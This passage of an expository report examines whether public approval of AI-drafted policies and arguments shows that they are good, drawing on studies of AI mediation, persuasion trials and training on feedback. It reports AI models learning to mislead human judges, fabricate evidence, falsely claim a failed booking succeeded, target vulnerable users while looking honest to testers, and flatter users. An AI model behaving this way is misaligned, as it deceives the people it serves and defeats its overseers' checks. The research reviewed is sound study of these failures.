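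In Koster and colleagues' game, the richer player could punish a greedy majority by withholding coins, but many real minorities have no such power. If a congestion charge pushes lorries onto one street, the people who live there can't make the rest of the city worse off in return. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour majorities at minorities' expense. The game also had no outsiders who could be harmed without having a vote. It was over within half an hour, so a rule that paid well for ten rounds and ruined the fund in the twentieth would have looked excellent.

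The display may also have affected the vote. Players saw an equal split of the fund labelled as the "original" earnings, beside the amounts after the referee had stepped in. This made equality look like the default, so the strict equality referee seemed to do nothing. In a further check, players tried the libertarian rule before meeting the two referees, and the AI's rule still won. This changed what players were used to, but the screen apparently still presented equality as the default.

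A successor called HCMD-zero doesn't need researchers to invent rival rules. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, people first play two games under a random rule and vote for one of them. The system trains on imitations of those players, produces a better rule, and puts that rule to a new group. After about seven cycles, its rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people. The review warns that participants who know their votes will train the system might vote strategically to steer it. It also describes training on votes as a limited version of democracy because it leaves out deliberation.

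Voters judge most real policies from descriptions, and Koster and colleagues note that people sometimes choose differently when they read about an option than when they experience it. They also say that how a researcher worded an AI's rule would probably affect the result.

### When the proposal is also the pitch

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that writes statements for a divided group to endorse. The team, from the same laboratory, named it the "Habermas Machine" after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Voters have only the wording of the statements to judge. About five people consider a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each privately writes a paragraph in answer. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank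 them. The system counts the predicted rankings as if they were ballots, and the group then votes on the winners. Members write criticisms of the statement they chose, the system revises it, and they vote again.

The team compared the system with trained human mediators in 75 groups, promising the mediators a generous bonus for each winning statement. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. Outside raters also found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the group's opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

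Some of the AI's advantage came from length. Its statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, and participants' ratings and rankings all varied with length. People still agreed more strongly with the AI's statements after the researchers adjusted for this. But tone and vagueness can also win endorsement, and they are harder to measure than length and can't be removed without changing the proposal.

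*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when the team removed the system's components one at a time, the simulated election mattered most for endorsement. That election is itself a contest for the most popular draft, run by a machine before anyone votes. The paper also warns that optimising for endorsement in very large groups might produce short, bland statements. The 2024 experiments didn't find this, but their groups had at most five members.

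If the aim is a statement that a group can share, the group's endorsement is very good evidence of success, because the two are nearly the same thing. Tessler and colleagues also checked whether the system sided with the majority. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. People preferred the revised versions about two-thirds of the time, and a separate experiment showed that the criticisms themselves improved the statements.

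Endorsement is much weaker evidence that a statement recommends a good policy. The system doesn't check facts, and the researchers say that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. In an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, they left out the usual fact-finding and expert testimony. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51% over the sessions. A vote would have rejected the idea before the sessions and narrowly passed it afterwards, and there is no way to tell from the experiment which majority was right.

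The statements seem to have helped change people's minds. In the main experiments, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 23% to 39% in the first batch, with similar rises in the others. When people only read and rated one another's opinions, agreement didn't increase. The researchers tested whether slanted statements had moved people towards the AI's own leanings and found no significant relationship. Views converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from mediation in general. The vote can't show whether people were learning from one another or settling on a comfortable form of words.

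Critics have mostly questioned whether consensus is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that Habermas himself never thought deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Another problem is who votes. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, a statement can win easily without being put to the people most likely to look for faults in it.

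*Habermolt* (2026) delegates the deliberation itself to AI representatives, because people have limited time to read and reply. If such representatives also judged the proposals, approval would depend on how well they predicted the judgments of the people they represented. The simulated players in the investment game imitated a much simpler decision and still misjudged the vote when inequality was greatest.

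### Drafting a policy with the public

Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, used AI to draft whole policies and showed voters the arguments on both sides. The policies told AI assistants how to handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. For each policy, 250 to 300 Americans learned about the issue, wrote their views and voted on one another's answers. The software scored each answer by its support in whichever demographic group liked it least, so an answer that Democrats loved and Republicans hated scored badly. GPT-4 turned the best-scoring answers into 30 to 40 clauses, and staff chose between 7 and 15 of them. Experts revised the draft, a second group of 250 to 300 people criticised it, and a new sample of 1,000 people voted on the policy.

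Before that last vote, people saw earlier participants' reasons for and against the policy. Overall support was 75% for the medical policy, 78% for vaccines and 81% for wars and conflicts, and it was at least 70% in every demographic group the researchers checked. Each policy took about two weeks and cost around $10,000.

Because the sample was new, these figures can't be explained by the drafts happening to suit the few hundred people who helped write them. Showing both sides should also have weakened any one-sided pitch. But support for each policy rose after people went through it clause by clause, although the text hadn't changed. They may have understood it better by then, or they may have agreed with a series of reasonable-sounding sentences and then felt committed to the whole policy.

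Konya and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective way to measure a policy's quality. They asked GPT-4 to compare every clause with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and it found no conflicts. This test was easy to pass, since GPT-4 rated most of the comparisons neutral.

Support for individual clauses hints at what voters liked. Doctors who reviewed the medical draft asked for a ranking of sources, with medical societies' guidelines at the top and individual doctors' opinions at the bottom. The resulting clause got 64% support, the second-lowest figure in the policy. The most popular clause, at 81%, required the AI always to say that it isn't a doctor. Both may be good rules, but the doctors' contribution was clearly not why people supported the policy.

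The voters also had nothing to compare the policies with. In the investment game, every rule was tested against another, and the Habermas Machine was tested against human mediators. Here people said only whether they supported the one policy they were shown. A policy written by a committee of doctors might also have got 75%, or even 90%. The sample was also more excited about AI than Americans in general.

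## Experiments that train AI models on approval

In the investment game, the AI system could win votes only by changing the policy. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead had models write speeches for political candidates. These models could win votes only by changing the speeches, because the candidates themselves stayed the same.

### Speeches trained on simulated votes

El and Zou used two small language models, Qwen and Llama, with eight billion weights each, to write one-paragraph speeches for 1,024 candidates for the US Congress, based on the candidates' biographies. They instructed the models to make the speeches as compelling as possible but faithful to the biography. For every candidate, 20 simulated voters read two speeches, commented on them and picked one. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, played all the voters from short character sketches, some of them of film characters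 such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

The researchers used two training methods. They fine-tuned a model on the speeches that most voters preferred in the simpler one, and also trained it to predict the voters' comments in the other, which they call text feedback. The trained and untrained versions then competed by writing speeches about 1,024 new candidates. The excess win rate is the trained version's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points.

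| Model and training | Excess win rate | Speeches with disinformation, before and after | Speeches with populist language, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, preferred speeches only | 2.41 | 5.70% → 6.97% | 26.69% → 30.01% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 3.04 | 5.70% → 7.23% | 26.69% → 29.87% |
| Llama, preferred speeches only | 4.16 | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.45% |
| Llama, text feedback | 4.87 | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.97% |

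El and Zou's abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the two figures come from different models. The vote gain is from Llama trained with text feedback. The rise in disinformation is from Qwen trained only on preferred speeches, and that version's vote share rose by just 2.4 points. Llama's disinformation rose by 26%, which is only about 14 more speeches out of 1,024.

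The measure of disinformation is also narrow. El and Zou asked GPT-4o whether each speech contained a number or statistic that wasn't in the biography. This check would miss an invented endorsement and could flag a correct calculation from dates in the biography. GPT-4o's answers also varied across three runs. In one run, it flagged 5.47% of the speeches by Llama trained with text feedback, compared with 5.66% of those by untrained Llama.

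Invented numbers can't explain most of the extra votes. If training simply added them to 14 more speeches, and each of those speeches went from losing every vote to winning every vote, they would account for at most 1.3 points of Llama's 4.87-point gain. The rest presumably came from tone, structure and emphasis. El and Zou measured part of this by looking for populist phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people". In one example, the untrained model described a candidate as a defender of the Constitution, and the trained model described him as opposing "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution".

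What the models learned also depended on the voters. El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won even more votes, and the average excess for text feedback was 6.0 points instead of 4.0. Populist language rose by 19% on average, but disinformation didn't rise on average. So training on votes doesn't always produce more invented numbers, even when it wins more votes.

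No real voters read the speeches, but El and Zou did test people on a similar task in which the models wrote sales pitches for products. Participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to what the simulation predicted. There were only 38 participants, and the researchers counted each choice as independent, so the result is less certain than their statistics suggest. El and Zou also point out that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish made-up facts, which simulated voters may not do. Other researchers have tested AI-written political messages on people in randomised trials.

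If real voters responded the same way, a gain of 4.87 points in vote share would be enough to pass any congestion charge, good or bad, that would otherwise have won more than about 45% of the vote.

### Right answers and approved answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) chose tasks with known answers so they could measure approval and correctness separately. This would not be possible with a campaign speech, which nobody can mark right or wrong. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way of training a model on people's ratings.

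In the reading task, a model received a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with two different reward models, one built from people's judgments of arguments about such passages and the other from general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. In the programming task, another model wrote short programs. The researchers rewarded it when a program passed its two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that human judges mostly tried a few simple tests.

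People then judged the answers without knowing whether they came from the trained or the untrained version. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each reading question and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

Approval rose by 6.0 points in the reading task with the specialised reward model, by 9.4 with the general one, and by 14.3 in programming. Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The judges became much more likely to approve wrong answers, which limits how strong their approval can be as evidence. The last two columns of this table give the highest likelihood ratio that approval could have, assuming that judges approve every right answer.

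| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training | Highest possible ratio before | Highest possible ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 3.4 | 2.1 |

The judges put in as much effort after the models were trained as before. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the trained models' mistakes were harder to find. The untrained reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, or made up evidence that had nothing to do with the question. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing. The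 programs became harder to read and better at passing the judges' own tests. One program passed all four tests that a judge wrote for it but only 27% of the full set.

### The missing passages

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll wanted to build on this work, so they reran its code. They published the results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), on the blog track of ICLR, a machine learning conference. The reading model gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers, A in some runs and B in others.

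The code cut the passages off after 482 tokens (words or parts of words), while the full passages averaged about 5,000. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model scored arguments about the story without receiving any of the passage.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full text, switched to a newer version of Llama, and had it reason before choosing an answer. With these changes, training on the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed at around 50%, the same as guessing.

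To see how much the missing text mattered, they cut the passages again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the text seems to explain most of the improvement. It doesn't explain all of it, because accuracy fell slightly as the reward rose in the original experiment but not in this one. The newer Llama or the added reasoning may explain that difference.

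Wen and colleagues told their critics that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information, since real judges often lack the time or material to check an answer. That is reasonable to study, but the paper didn't mention that the passage was missing and presented its set-up as standard practice. A developer who wanted correct answers would be unlikely to withhold the passage from both the model and its judge.

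The critique doesn't overturn all of the original findings. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often people would approve the repaired model's wrong answers. They also didn't retrain the model that used the specialised reward model, although it had the same fault. In the programming task, they found that the experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they didn't retrain that model. They accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but argue that this experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary training has that effect.

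### When training on approval teaches competence

A model can learn to be right from approval only if it has the information it needs and whoever approves its answers can often tell whether they are right. The original reading experiment met neither condition. The model had so little text that it had almost no way to produce better answers, so training could improve only its arguments. In terms of the earlier selection model, quality hardly varied, so nearly all the gain in approval had to come from pitch.

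An AI system that drafts a congestion charge without traffic data is much like the model with the shortened passage, and residents who have only the leaflet are like the reward model that never saw the story. Giving the system the data and giving residents a way to check its forecasts could both help. The repaired experiment doesn't show which matters more, because Chandna and colleagues restored the passage to the model and the reward model together. Their reward model could also read a whole story at once, whereas most residents will never read a traffic study, and the judges in the human study had only three minutes for a passage of thousands of words.

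Wen and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on correctness. The reading model earned a reward only for the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. If this run used the same shortened passages, some improvement was possible without the full text, so the choice of reward was also part of the problem.

Training the reading model on correctness didn't reward it for explaining its answers well. Its judges often found the explanations unconvincing and said they were unsure. Similarly, if a city trained its system on measured traffic and welfare and ignored votes, the system might design better charges but lose more referendums. A loss would then be weaker evidence that a charge was bad. The programming judges, though, became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely, perhaps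 because they could run the programs and didn't have to rely on the model's explanation.

### A prosecutor rewarded for changing minds

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model to persuade a stubborn listener produced more made-up evidence than training it to persuade a neutral one. Voters who are hard to persuade may therefore not be a safeguard, because a proposer might make up evidence instead of giving them good reasons.

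The researchers used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. In each game, a small language model acted as the prosecutor and a larger one as the juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence that the juror couldn't see, and three turns to argue for a conviction. After each turn, the juror gave its estimated probability of a conviction. A neutral juror started at 50% and a stubborn one at 10%. The prosecutor's reward was the total change in this probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format. The researchers instructed the prosecutor to be honest, but the reward didn't depend on honesty or the defendant's guilt.

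Training for 100 steps raised the average shift against the stubborn juror from 49 to 86 points for a prosecutor with four billion weights, and from 37 to 86 points for one with eight billion. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. By the end, nearly every game against the stubborn juror contained at least one, compared with 73% of games against the neutral juror. Both prosecutors also made up more claims in two settings where they hadn't trained, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

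An average shift of 86 points takes a juror from 10% confidence in guilt to 96%. If only 10% of defendants were guilty, a rational juror who knew how the prosecutor operated could become more confident in some cases and less in others, but her confidence would have to average 10% across many cases. The same constraint limits what a proposer can achieve in Bayesian persuasion. Wei and colleagues had told the model juror to follow Bayes' rule, but it evidently didn't account for the fact that the prosecutor would argue for conviction in every case. The 10% is a presumption of innocence rather than a measured rate of guilt, but the true rate would have to be far higher to justify an average of 96%.

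Wei and colleagues sorted the prosecutors' tactics into 31 acceptable and 11 unacceptable ones, which they call misaligned, and compared how strongly each was associated with the juror's final belief. Misrepresenting the evidence and making up facts were among the tactics most strongly associated with conviction, but so was logical argument. The reward did not depend on whether a tactic was acceptable, so training could favour whichever was easiest to learn. Some of the categories are debatable. For example, "I urge you to update your belief" counts as belief coercion, although a human prosecutor might say much the same without anyone objecting.

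Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate. When the researchers asked the prosecutors whether their own made-up claims were true, the trained versions accepted more of them than the untrained versions. All versions made more mistakes when asked during a trial than outside one. A proposer could therefore mislead voters with claims it wouldn't recognise as false, and asking it whether its leaflet is accurate wouldn't reliably reveal the problem.

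### Safeguards against misleading arguments

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies against the stubborn juror. Listing the acceptable and unacceptable tactics in the instructions reduced the use of unacceptable ones by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger, before any reinforcement learning. Examples of honest arguments written by a stronger model helped more in the smaller model. But when the researchers then rewarded belief shift alone, the models soon went back to the tactics they had been told to avoid. Sometimes a model correctly listed the forbidden tactics in its written reasoning, then used them in its argument anyway.

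Teaching the models to recognise fabricated claims didn't help much either. They learned to spot these claims almost perfectly but still used about as many unacceptable tactics as before. In this experiment, at least, a model had no incentive to omit a claim it could identify as false unless doing so affected its reward.

Penalties did affect the reward, subtracting 30 points of belief shift for each unacceptable tactic. Combined with the instructions and the honest examples, the penalties reduced the number of unacceptable tactics per game by 72% in the smaller model and 61% in the larger one. The combination also limited how persuasive the models became. The smaller model's average belief shift rose by 31%, compared with about 75% when it was trained on belief shift alone. The combination gave a better balance of persuasion and honesty than any single measure, similar to that of GPT-5.4-mini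 and GPT-5.5, two much stronger OpenAI models.

The jurors were simulated and the models were small, so the exact numbers may not carry over to people or to larger systems. The same model played the juror, imposed the penalties and counted the unacceptable tactics at the end. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from prosecutors finding tactics that it didn't recognise. The penalties worked better against coercion than against distortion, which is the more serious problem for someone trying to learn from a vote.

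An auditor could count fabrications in these games because every trial had a complete list of evidence. For a congestion charge, someone would first have to establish what the proposer knew, including any forecasts it left out. Without that record, an auditor could penalize obviously false claims but would miss many that are merely unsupported.

### A chatbot that users liked too much

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The update also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explains that, among other changes, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, most of OpenAI's own tests looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new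 version seemed to like it. The release process included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the update.

The trial was much like a vote, and the update won. But the update was a mistake by OpenAI's published standard for model behavior, which discourages sycophancy. Users approved of a more flattering model, and they might well have approved of a more helpful one too. Their approval was therefore weak evidence of which kind OpenAI had built, and the doubts of a few experienced testers were better evidence.

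Ratings may not have been the only cause. OpenAI thinks that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A city could likewise ask residents about a charge a year after it began. That would make some false promises harder to sustain, but residents might simply have got used to the charge, as may have happened in Stockholm.

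OpenAI could see the problem quickly because 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and it could restore the previous version in about a day. A city that builds a metro line because of a persuasive leaflet will take longer to find its mistake and may not be able to reverse it.

### Telling different users different things

Some failures are much harder for users to notice than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of Llama on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Carroll, who also co-wrote a critique of Wen and colleagues' experiment, distinguishes there between users' ratings and those of paid annotators, who follow a developer's instructions.

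In one task, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking system failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give a poor rating if the model admitted it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea. In another task, it learned to agree strongly with users' political opinions, however extreme. The model had already had safety training, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training on these tasks.

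Nobody in the booking task could see what had happened, so everyone was equally easy to deceive. Voters are in the same position when a policy's effects are hidden or far off. A proposer can then win their approval by reporting a successful pilot, whether or not the pilot worked, just as the model could win approval by reporting a successful booking.

Other weaknesses affect only some people. Williams and colleagues tested this with simulated users who wanted support for harmful habits such as drug use. Most rated sensible advice highly, but a minority were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and rewarded encouragement. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their habits, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

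The researchers designed these users to be exploitable, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. But a small group can decide a close vote. If a chatbot answering residents' questions turned 2% of a city's voters from no to yes, a defeat by 51% to 49% would become a win by the same margin. An official who tested the chatbot by posing as a typical resident would see only its honest answers.

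As a safeguard, Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples to the training, which did little to stop the manipulation but improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This worked somewhat better, although the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model, and sometimes better.

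## Randomised trials of AI persuasion on policy questions

Researchers have run large trials in which people discuss a political question with an AI system, and they choose which side it argues. The policy stays the same, so these trials show how much the pitch alone can change approval.

### Persuasion by volume of facts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models. Each person rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers told the model which position to defend, using a list of 707 positions balanced between left and right. They measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between participants who had these chats and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

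The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points. An August 2024 version was 3.5 points less persuasive, apparently because OpenAI had trained it differently after the initial next-word training. The researchers estimate that building a model with ten times as much computing power would add less, only about 1.6 points.

To make models more persuasive, the researchers also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The AI then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. The earlier selection model's contest between 100 drafts works the same way, but here the contest is repeated throughout a conversation. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to the effect of two open Llama models, which had averaged 7.3 points without it. The smaller one became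 about as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their 12 replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

The researchers also compared eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to offer facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective than the basic instruction. Across strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.4 points on average.

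About 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasion, in points | Share of claims that were accurate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Llama with replies chosen by the reward model | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama trained to copy persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
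| Llama told to make up evidence | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

The last row suggests that false claims were a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. In the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, co-author David Rand says, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A model that has to produce many facts quickly seems to get more of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. It made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

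### One ballot measure argued both ways

In November 2024, Massachusetts voted on a measure to legalise and regulate some psychedelic drugs. Shortly before the vote, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues asked 501 people how strongly they supported the measure, then had each of them talk to an AI (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). Strong opponents talked to either an AI that argued for a yes vote or a control AI that didn't try to persuade them. Strong supporters talked to either an AI that argued for a no vote or the control. Everyone else talked to an AI that argued for one side or the other.

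| Support beforehand, out of 100 | Conversations compared | People | Difference in support afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | Yes AI against control | 99 | +14.8 |
| 20 to 80 | Yes AI against no AI | 193 | +22.7 |
| Above 80 | No AI against control | 209 | −5.6 |

The middle row matters most for judging whether approval is evidence of quality. The trial randomly assigned these people to one of two AIs, and support for the measure afterwards differed by 22.7 points between the groups. Because the measure was identical for both groups, that difference can't be evidence of its quality.

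Checking the AIs' facts might not have solved the problem, because carefully selected facts can support either side of many policy questions. Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, who refereed *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, note in the published reviews that the AIs gave accurate information for both positions on the measure.

Opponents moved further than supporters, but this doesn't establish that yes was the easier side to argue, because the two groups are different people and supporters may have known more about the subject. There were also only 99 opponents, so the true effect on them could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points. The middle group received no neutral conversation, so we can't tell from its 22.7-point gap which AI had the larger effect.

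Lin and colleagues ran similar trials before three national elections, comparing people who talked to AIs supporting rival candidates. On a 100-point scale of preference between the candidates, the gap between the two groups was 2.9 points in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. When the researchers told the AIs to avoid facts and evidence, the gap shrank by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland. This is stronger evidence that factual claims help persuade people than a correlation would be, because the researchers varied the instruction. Removing personalisation in Poland made no clear difference.

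In the American presidential trial, about a third of each person's change of mind remained more than a month later, or about a quarter if everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their original view. By then, the difference in candidate preference between the two groups was too small to distinguish from chance. In Hackenburg and colleagues' British trials, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

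### AI against champion debaters

If persuasion depends on the supply of facts, an AI has a large advantage over people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research and earned bonuses for changing people's minds. The AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

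Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have said in their old conversations. Afterwards they trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers then limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

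The limits cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. They also changed its speed and the length of its messages, so the result alone doesn't prove that the claims were responsible. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Listeners' sense that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

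Suppose an AI drafts a congestion charge and answers residents' questions about it, while volunteers from a residents' association respond to the proposal. The AI can offer three times as many facts as a volunteer in a conversation of the same length, whether the charge is good or bad.

### Whether the truth is easier to argue for

Persuasion would help good policies more than bad ones if true conclusions were easier to argue for. To test this, researchers need to take a question with a known answer and have an AI argue each side to similar listeners. Evaluators could likewise have an AI argue for and against a policy proposal.

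Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. One participant named the theory that the government controls people's behaviour by spraying chemicals from planes. The researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against each participant's theory. In the first three trials, a fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. The table shows the change in belief on a 100-point scale.

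| AI | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the true side had no consistent advantage. In the first trial, people even rated the AI's arguments stronger when it promoted the theory.

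One difference in that trial was that 16% of people shifted by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, but only 7% did when it argued for the theory. The side against was nearly always the true one. Costello and colleagues found this difference after the fact, though they saw it again with the newer models. A ballot doesn't record how far anyone moved, so someone who went from 49 to 51 counts as much as someone who went from 5 to 95.

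Instructing the AI to use only accurate arguments reduced its ability to promote the theories by about two-thirds but barely changed its ability to refute them. Part of the reduction occurred because the AI refused to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, and often argued against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect, partly by paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. A leaflet about a congestion charge could do the same by reporting only the streets where traffic fell.

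GPT-5.2 showed a much bigger advantage for the truth. When the researchers told it to promote a conspiracy theory, it usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. So where the truth had a clear advantage on average, it came mainly from what the AI was willing to say, not from listeners spotting bad arguments. If an AI refused to defend bad policies, winning a vote would be much better evidence that its proposal was good. But an AI can recognise a famous conspiracy theory from its training, and it has no such record for judging a new congestion charge.

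Participants were more discriminating about what they would say in public. Costello and colleagues asked people in the last trial to draft a social media post about the theory and say whether they would share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the share willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. When the AI argued for the theory, posts changed much less. If the same holds for policies, public debate may favour the truth more than private conversations with a chatbot do. But the posts were never published, and people may be more embarrassed to repeat a conspiracy theory than a doubtful claim about a policy, such as a traffic forecast.

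Nearly all the theories were false, so the true side was nearly always the sceptical side. The trials therefore can't show whether any advantage came from being true or from being sceptical. They also don't cover disagreements over values, such as whether a charge is fair.

### From survey points to votes

The same average rise in ratings on a 100-point scale can change the result of a vote or leave every vote unchanged. Suppose 45 of every 100 residents rate the congestion charge at 70, ten rate it at 45 and 45 rate it at 20, and that people vote yes if their rating is above 50 and no otherwise. The charge gets 45% of the vote. If an AI raises everyone's rating by ten points, the ten who rated it at 45 switch to yes and the charge wins with 55%. If it raises only the supporters' ratings, from 70 to about 92, the average also rises by ten points but the charge still gets 45%.

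The two measures can be close. In Canada, the preference gap was 10.0 points, and the share of people who said they would vote for Mark Carney was 8.4 points higher after talking to the AI that supported him than after talking to the AI that supported his rival.

An AI also has to reach enough voters, close enough to polling day:

gain in vote share = share of voters reached × net share converted × share of the effect that lasts

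Suppose the charge would get 48% of the vote without the AI, and that for every hundred voters the AI talks to, a net ten switch to supporting it. The table shows how many voters the AI must talk to to raise support to 50%, where one more vote decides the result. The share of the effect that lasts ten months comes from the debating trials, where the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

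| When the conversations happen | Share of the effect left | Voters the AI must reach |
|---|---|---|
| On polling day | All | 20% |
| A month before | One-third | 60% |
| Ten months before | 14% | More than everyone |

The effects were smaller in the American presidential trial. Among people who talked to the pro-Harris AI, the share intending to vote for Kamala Harris rose by 2.1 points. At that rate, the AI would have to reach nearly every voter on polling day to gain two points.

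Supporters also have to turn out to vote, and the methods that change minds may not be the ones that get people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the methods that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that most increased signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight strategies.

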